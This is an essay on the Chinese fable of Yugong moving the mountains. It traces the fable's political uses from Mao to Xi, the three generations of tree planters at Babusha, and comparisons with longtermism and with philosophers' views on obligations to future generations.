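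The Red Flag Canal is still a valid example for defenders of the campaigns, despite the cases Shapiro describes. People worked with determination in both Lin County and Dianchi, so determination can't explain why one project worked and the other failed. The better explanation is that Lin County needed water and had a river within reach, whereas Kunming already had a useful lake and turned part of it into bad farmland. Speakers who praise the Yugong spirit naturally choose the canal as their example, and a listener who knew only the canal would overestimate what that spirit can do.

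### Modernisation and poverty

The slogan remained in use after Mao's death. A Japanese visitor's essay, *愚公移山*, published by Doshisha University, describes two trips to Xi'an during the drive for the Four Modernizations, the reform programme for agriculture, industry, defence and science. The visitor saw the fable's title in huge characters on house fronts and factory walls all over the countryside. The mountains now stood for the obstacles to a modern economy.

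Xi Jinping, who took over the Party leadership in 2012, used the mountains to stand for poverty. At a national conference on poverty in November 2015, he called on officials to show Yugong's resolve and win the battle against rural poverty by 2020. In February 2021 he declared the battle won, by China's own poverty line. Like Mao in 1945, Xi applied a story about endless generations of work to a task he expected to see finished, in this case within about five years.

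Xi's appeal at a New Year gathering on 30 December 2016 was broader. According to Wu, he said that everyone in China had a leading part and a share of the responsibility on a "new Long March", and called for the spirit of Yugong and the spirit of carrying the revolution through to the end. The last phrase also comes from Mao's camp, which used it as the title of its New Year message for 1949. Xi's appeal was to push a common cause forward until it reached a glorious far shore, with no particular mountain identified.

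Officials have also begun to value the fable as heritage. Li Gengxiang (李庚香), who heads the Party group of Henan's federation of social sciences, published *列子对道家思想承启作用的贡献探析*, an article on Liezi's place in Daoism, in 2024. He calls the story's contribution to the Communist victory immeasurable and hopes it will give scholars from Henan, where by tradition Liezi lived, more confidence in their own culture. Li cites Mao's speech, which used the story to attack the old society, as a reason to rank Liezi, the story's supposed author, higher among the ancients.

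The video course from the Center for Language Education and Cooperation is more cautious about nature than the posters of the 1960s. Its presenters cite the relocation programme, the Red Flag Canal and desert control in the north as examples, and they recommend adapting to local conditions and balancing human needs with the environment. Desert control most closely resembles Yugong's plan, since at Babusha, in Gansu province, the children and grandchildren of the first foresters have taken over the planting.

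## The parable and projects longer than a lifetime

The Babusha farm is a good test of Yugong's assumption that his descendants will carry on his work, because journalists have recorded who took over from whom and how willingly.

### Three generations at Babusha

Babusha lies in Gulang county, on the southern edge of the Tengger Desert. By 1981 the sand was moving towards its villages and fields at about 7.5 metres a year, as Hu and Ma report in *Three generations turn desert fight into a green legacy in Gansu* (2026). That year six villagers aged fifty or over, now known as the Six Old Men, contracted to plant 5,000 hectares of shifting dunes. In each of the first three years, most of their saplings died. In the fourth, according to Red Star News, they learned to pack wheat straw around each planting hole before putting in the tree, and, helped by a wet spring, most of that year's saplings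 lived. He Zhongqiang, the son of one founder, told the paper that the six had agreed that if they couldn't control the sand in their lifetimes, their descendants would.

Guo Chaoming's health failed first, and in 1982 he called back his son Guo Wangang, who was thirty and had a sales job at the county supply cooperative. He Falin died in 1991 and left his share of the work to He Zhongqiang. Shi Man, who died in 1992, asked his son Shi Yinshan to bury him on a sand ridge near the farm so that he could watch the desert turn green. Li Nan (2019), in *Passing on the Green Baton*, describes sons and sons-in-law from all the other families taking over from the early 1990s. The third generation arrived in 2016, when Guo Wangang called his nephew Guo Xi home from a job elsewhere.

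The families finished planting the founders' original 5,000 hectares in 2000, according to Li, or in 2003, according to Red Star News. They then took on other stretches of desert, one of them 80 kilometres away, and have now planted several times the original area. Red Star News and Hu and Ma put the total so far at about 32,000 hectares, while 李, 邱 and colleagues (2026), in *实绩说Vlog丨八步沙治沙人*, a video report for the state news agency Xinhua, give about 23,000.

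Xi Jinping visited in August 2019 and said that the new era needed more "contemporary Yugongs" like the Six Old Men. China Central Television repeated the remark in July 2026. China Daily's *Three generations of 'six old men' turn desert into oasis* (2019) credits the whole achievement to the "Yu Gong Spirit". Local people told the reporter Khan (2022) that the phrase means the tireless effort of generations to change an environment that seems impossible to change. Other writers use "contemporary Yugong" more loosely. 网易's *不信天,不认命!历时7年,这位“当代愚公”铺就绝壁天路* applies it to Mao Xianglin, a village leader in Chongqing whose neighbours cut a road through cliffs in seven years.

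Babusha shows that families can hand on hard, badly paid work twice, but this is weak evidence that they could do it a hundred times. If the families had only a 50% chance of carrying on at each handover, the farm would still get through two handovers a quarter of the time. Reporters also tend not to cover farms where the sons stayed in town instead of taking over the work.

The founders also had a much easier case to make than Yugong. They had planted 2,800 hectares within ten years, so they saw results themselves. The original contract took only about two decades, and it outlasted most of them mainly because they started late in life.

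Babusha also differs from the parable in that a planted desert needs looking after, while a levelled mountain stays level for a very long time. In China Daily's *Generational efforts turn desert green* (2026), Guo Wangang quotes a saying that growing trees in the desert is one part planting and nine parts tending, and warns that without water a big tree "can disappear just like that". The farm nearly went bankrupt in the mid-1990s, when government subsidies stopped. A bank loan, a new well and cash crops saved it, and perseverance alone probably would not have. China Daily's *Babusha's desert 'soldiers' hold back sands* reports that the farm later had 20 employees and hired some 300 local people a year for planting projects, so most of the people now doing the digging are not the founders' descendants. Much of the money for this came from a tree-planting app.

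### Moving the Earth

The largest project named after the fable is fictional. It appears in *The Wandering Earth 2* (2023), a Chinese film directed by Frant Gwo and a prequel to his 2019 film *The Wandering Earth*. Both films are loosely based on a story by the novelist Liu Cixin. The Sun is expanding and will swallow the Earth within a century, so the world's governments plan to build ten thousand fusion engines and push the planet to another star. They first call this the Moving Mountain Project, or *Yishan jihua* in Chinese, whose first two characters are the last two of the fable's title. A rival plan, the Digital Life Project, would preserve human minds as software. *What can a science fiction blockbuster teach us about China's worldview* (2024), an article about a panel discussion of the film, describes the choice between the two projects as central to the plot.

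The voyage takes 2,500 years, or about a hundred generations, so nobody who builds the engines will see the new sun. Like Yugong, the builders start work that they expect their descendants to finish. In the terms of the student debate about the fable, however, the Moving Mountain Project counts as moving house, because people leave the obstacle where it is and take their home elsewhere.

The film's planners also depend less than Yugong does on the loyalty of their descendants. Yugong's great-grandson can quit and walk around the mountains, but a generation born between two stars has nowhere else to go, so it would keep the engines running whether or not it admired the founders. This solves Yugong's difficult problem of keeping a project going over many generations by taking away the descendants' choice.

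### Yugong and longtermism

Longtermist writers seem to have made little or no use of the fable, though they write about the distant future and often use thought experiments. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of the effective altruism movement, doesn't mention it in *The Case for Longtermism*, where he defines longtermism as the view that making the distant future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". The fable is still worth comparing with longtermism because Yugong and the longtermists mean different things by working for the future.

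MacAskill argues that future people count, that there could be a great many of them, and that we can make their lives better or worse. Greaves and Tarsney set out a stronger version in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. On this argument, the expected benefits of reducing the risk of human extinction from new technology are vastly greater than the most good that anyone could plausibly do within the next hundred years, so far-future impact is the most important feature of the most important things people can do today.

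Yugong makes no such comparison. He wants a road to the south because the detour annoys him, and he would presumably want it just as much if only his family would ever use it. The work takes generations because the job is so large. A longtermist would ask what the road does for the future and whether the same labour could do more elsewhere, and might well advise him to stop.

A brief task can also have lasting effects. MacAskill imagines dropping a glass bottle on a hiking trail, where a child might cut herself on the glass a week or a century later. One person can clear it up in a minute, and nobody has to continue the work.

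| Action | Who has to work | What remains if successors stop |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing up broken glass | One hiker, once | The full benefit |
| Levelling Yugong's mountains | Every generation until the road is open | Slightly lower mountains and no road |
| Planting at Babusha | Every generation, with no end date | Trees that may die for lack of care |
| Preventing a nuclear war this century | People alive this century | A future that later generations can still lose |

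The last row is less like the first than it may seem. MacAskill cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century is one in six. Suppose the risk stayed at one in six in every century after that. Humanity would then survive five more centuries on average. If the present generation removed all of this century's risk, the average would rise to six. That would be a very good result for a hundred years' work, but far short of the millions of centuries that MacAskill says are possible. To reach those, later generations would have to keep the risk low too, so longtermists, like the old man, need their descendants to continue the work.

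Their usual answer is that the present is unusually dangerous, and that a civilisation which gets through it may be much safer afterwards. MacAskill thinks the present is exceptional, and points to nuclear weapons, engineered viruses, artificial intelligence and an economy that doubles every 19 years or so. If he's right about the danger and it later passes, one generation's efforts could matter for a very long time. Yugong has no such opportunity, because his basket of earth counts for as much as any other.

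MacAskill also writes that "no outside force" will save civilisation from disaster. Yugong didn't count on one either, but he got one.

### Working for people not yet born

In Yugong's plan, many generations dig and only the last uses the road. Immanuel Kant saw the same pattern in human progress. In "Idea for a Universal History with a Cosmopolitan Aim" (1784), he found it strange that earlier generations should work on a building in which only the latest will live. He accepted this as necessary for progress, because individuals die while the species goes on, and he thought only the species could develop human abilities fully.

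The Russian writer Alexander Herzen rejected the idea that people should work only for a future they will not see. In *From the Other Shore* (1850), he asked whether the people of his day were to be caryatids, the stone women who serve as columns in Greek temples, holding up a floor for others to dance on. He thought that an infinitely distant goal was a deception and that a labourer needs something closer, if only his wages or some pleasure in the work.

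John Rawls discussed both men in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and thought their discomfort was natural but misplaced. Later generations can do nothing for us in return for what we do for them. Nobody can change this, so it is neither just nor unjust, but how much a society demands of each generation can be either. Rawls asks what rate of saving people would agree to if they did not know which generation they belonged to and had to want all earlier generations to have followed the same rule. Poor generations would save less than rich ones, and saving could stop once just institutions were secure.

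Rawls meant his test for whole societies, but it can also be applied to one household. Someone who didn't know where in Yugong's line he would be born would reject the plan with three carriers, because he would almost certainly spend his life carrying baskets and never see the road. The family that doubles every generation does better, because its last generation contains about half of everyone who ever digs, so about half the diggers would live to see the road. The founders would still get nothing, and they would also have more children to raise.

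Babusha meets Herzen's demand for something closer better than it meets the others. Liu Wancheng, who joined the farm in 1991, told China Daily that he earned just over 40 yuan a month at first and can now make more than 50,000 yuan a year. Each generation has also had its own reasons for the work. Guo Wangang told the Gansu Daily that the first fought the sand to survive, the second to live well and the third for a better environment. Yugong's family earns nothing from the mountain, and its only reason to dig stays the same in every generation.

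The other half of the complaint is about consent. Yugong's household agrees to the plan, but the sons' sons who are supposed to finish it aren't born yet. Guo Wangang was old enough to object. He gave up pay of 58 yuan a month to join men who received 40 and had to buy saplings and tools out of it. His father almost begged him, and the other founders discussed chipping in five yuan each a month to make up his pay. He still resented it for ten years. He changed his mind in May 1993, when a sandstorm killed 23 people in the county, many of them schoolchildren, and nearly killed him.

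Shi Guangyin sold 84 sheep in the 1980s to start planting trees in Dingbian county, Shaanxi. His son died in a road accident while fetching saplings. His grandson Shi Jianyang, who was twelve at the time, told Xinhua in August 2026 that he hated the work for years afterwards. Shi Jianyang now runs the planting.

Guo and Shi both came to accept the work, but this is a poor justification for pressing people into it, since those who never accepted it have left and nobody interviews them. A more convincing defence is that doing nothing also binds descendants. Guo Wangang's children would not have agreed to inherit a buried village. Every generation is born into conditions it did not choose, and the founders could only choose which ones. This defence is strong at Babusha, where the alternative was to lose the land, and weaker for Yugong, whose descendants would only have to keep going around the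 mountains.

How firmly the founders bind their successors also matters. Yugong predicts that his descendants will dig, but he cannot make them, so they can leave. The forester Zhang Li, whose family has worked in the Mu Us desert since 1959, has a more definite plan. She told the People's Daily that the state's planting programme runs until 2050 and that she intends her child to be the fourth generation to work there. Her child could still refuse, unlike anyone born aboard the wandering Earth.

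### Waiting for better tools

A spacecraft that leaves today might take so long to reach another star that a faster ship, built later, overtakes it. In "Interstellar Travel: The Wait Calculation and the Incentive Trap of Progress" (2006), Andrew Kennedy calculated that there is a best time to leave, as long as speeds keep improving. A crew that leaves then will overtake any that left earlier and won't be caught by any that leave later.

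In the simplest version, a trip would take T years at today's speed, and speed grows at a steady rate g. A crew that leaves after t years arrives t + T × e^(−gt) years from now. It arrives earliest if it leaves when the trip takes 1/g years. At 1% growth a year, the crew should wait until the trip takes a century.

Suppose Yugong's family also had to choose its tools once and keep them. With baskets, the three carriers need 4.6 × 10^15 years. If tools improved by 1% a year, the family should wait about 3,150 years to start, when the whole job would take a century. No technology has improved that steadily for so long, but a slower rate would lengthen the wait.

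Unlike a spacecraft between stars, which can't easily change engines, diggers can change tools halfway through. Rock that Yugong removes today stays removed, so an early start never delays the finish, but it hardly brings it forward either. If the family starts at once and its tools improve by 1% a year, it finishes after about 3,150 years. If it waits 3,000 years to start, it finishes only 21 years later than if it had started at once, so the work of 120 generations would save their descendants about two decades.

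Yugong is confident because the mountains will not grow. This is his best argument, but it also means his family would lose almost nothing by leaving the mountains for later. Zhisou could have raised this objection, which is much better than the one he made about the blade of grass.

At 7.5 metres a year, the sand at Babusha would have advanced about another 260 metres between 1981 and 2016, when Guo Xi came home and began to work with machines. The name Babusha means "eight steps of sand", supposedly because the desert began eight steps from people's doors, so the village might have been gone by then. The dangers MacAskill describes are urgent in the same way. People can't wait for better tools before trying to prevent a nuclear war if the war may come first.

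Better tools also come partly from people who are already doing the work. The Six Old Men learned about the straw by losing their trees, and the second generation developed a straw barrier that reduces erosion and holds moisture. Kennedy's "incentive trap" describes a related worry, that if everybody waits for progress, nobody makes any. It may also be harder for a family to remember to start after waiting 3,000 years than to remember to continue work it has already begun.

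Still, the later workers at both desert farms have been far more productive. Guo Xi says that his grandfather planted about two-thirds of a hectare a day, while a machine plants five or six times as much. In Dingbian, one digging machine does the work of 200 strong labourers. Shi Jianyang found that many of the trees from the 1980s were dying or falling over because his grandfather's generation had planted them without much thought for spacing or species. He has been replacing them with a pine that can live for 150 years. The old trees held the sand for forty years, and without them he might have had no forest to improve, though some of the early labour there looks wasted if one counts trees.

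### What descendants do for the living

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that posterity can do something for us, which Rawls had denied. By "afterlife" he means the survival of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects that most of them would be distressed and would find many of their activities less worth doing. Cancer research is the clearest example, since a cure might take longer than the time left, but he thinks art, scholarship and much else that has no such deadline would also seem less worthwhile.

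Scheffler adds a second case because readers might simply be upset about everyone dying at once. In this case, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but no more babies are born. He thinks people would still lose heart. We know that we will die, and we mostly get on with things. If the thought that nobody would come after us would stop us, then in some respects the existence of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own survival.

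Susan Wolf, who replies to Scheffler in the same book, is less sure. She thinks people facing the end could still look after one another, and that this would be worth doing. She also points out that humanity will die out eventually. If a near end would make what we do less valuable, it isn't obvious why a distant one doesn't. Scheffler's prediction about how people would react is also untested.

Even a modest version of his argument supports Yugong's project. Yugong is almost ninety and won't live to use a road that will take generations to build, but as long as he has descendants, he can spend his last years on something he considers worthwhile. He gets this benefit as soon as he moves the first basket of earth. It is close to the pleasure in the work that Herzen asked for, and it depends on people who don't exist yet. A few grandchildren might be enough, so it doesn't require the enormous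 numbers in the longtermist argument.

Scheffler's argument gives Yugong a reason to care whether his line continues, but it doesn't oblige his descendants to keep digging. A grandson who moved south and opened an inn would still meet Scheffler's standard for a descendant. Guo Xi, who has three children, hopes one of them will come back to Babusha after getting a good education.
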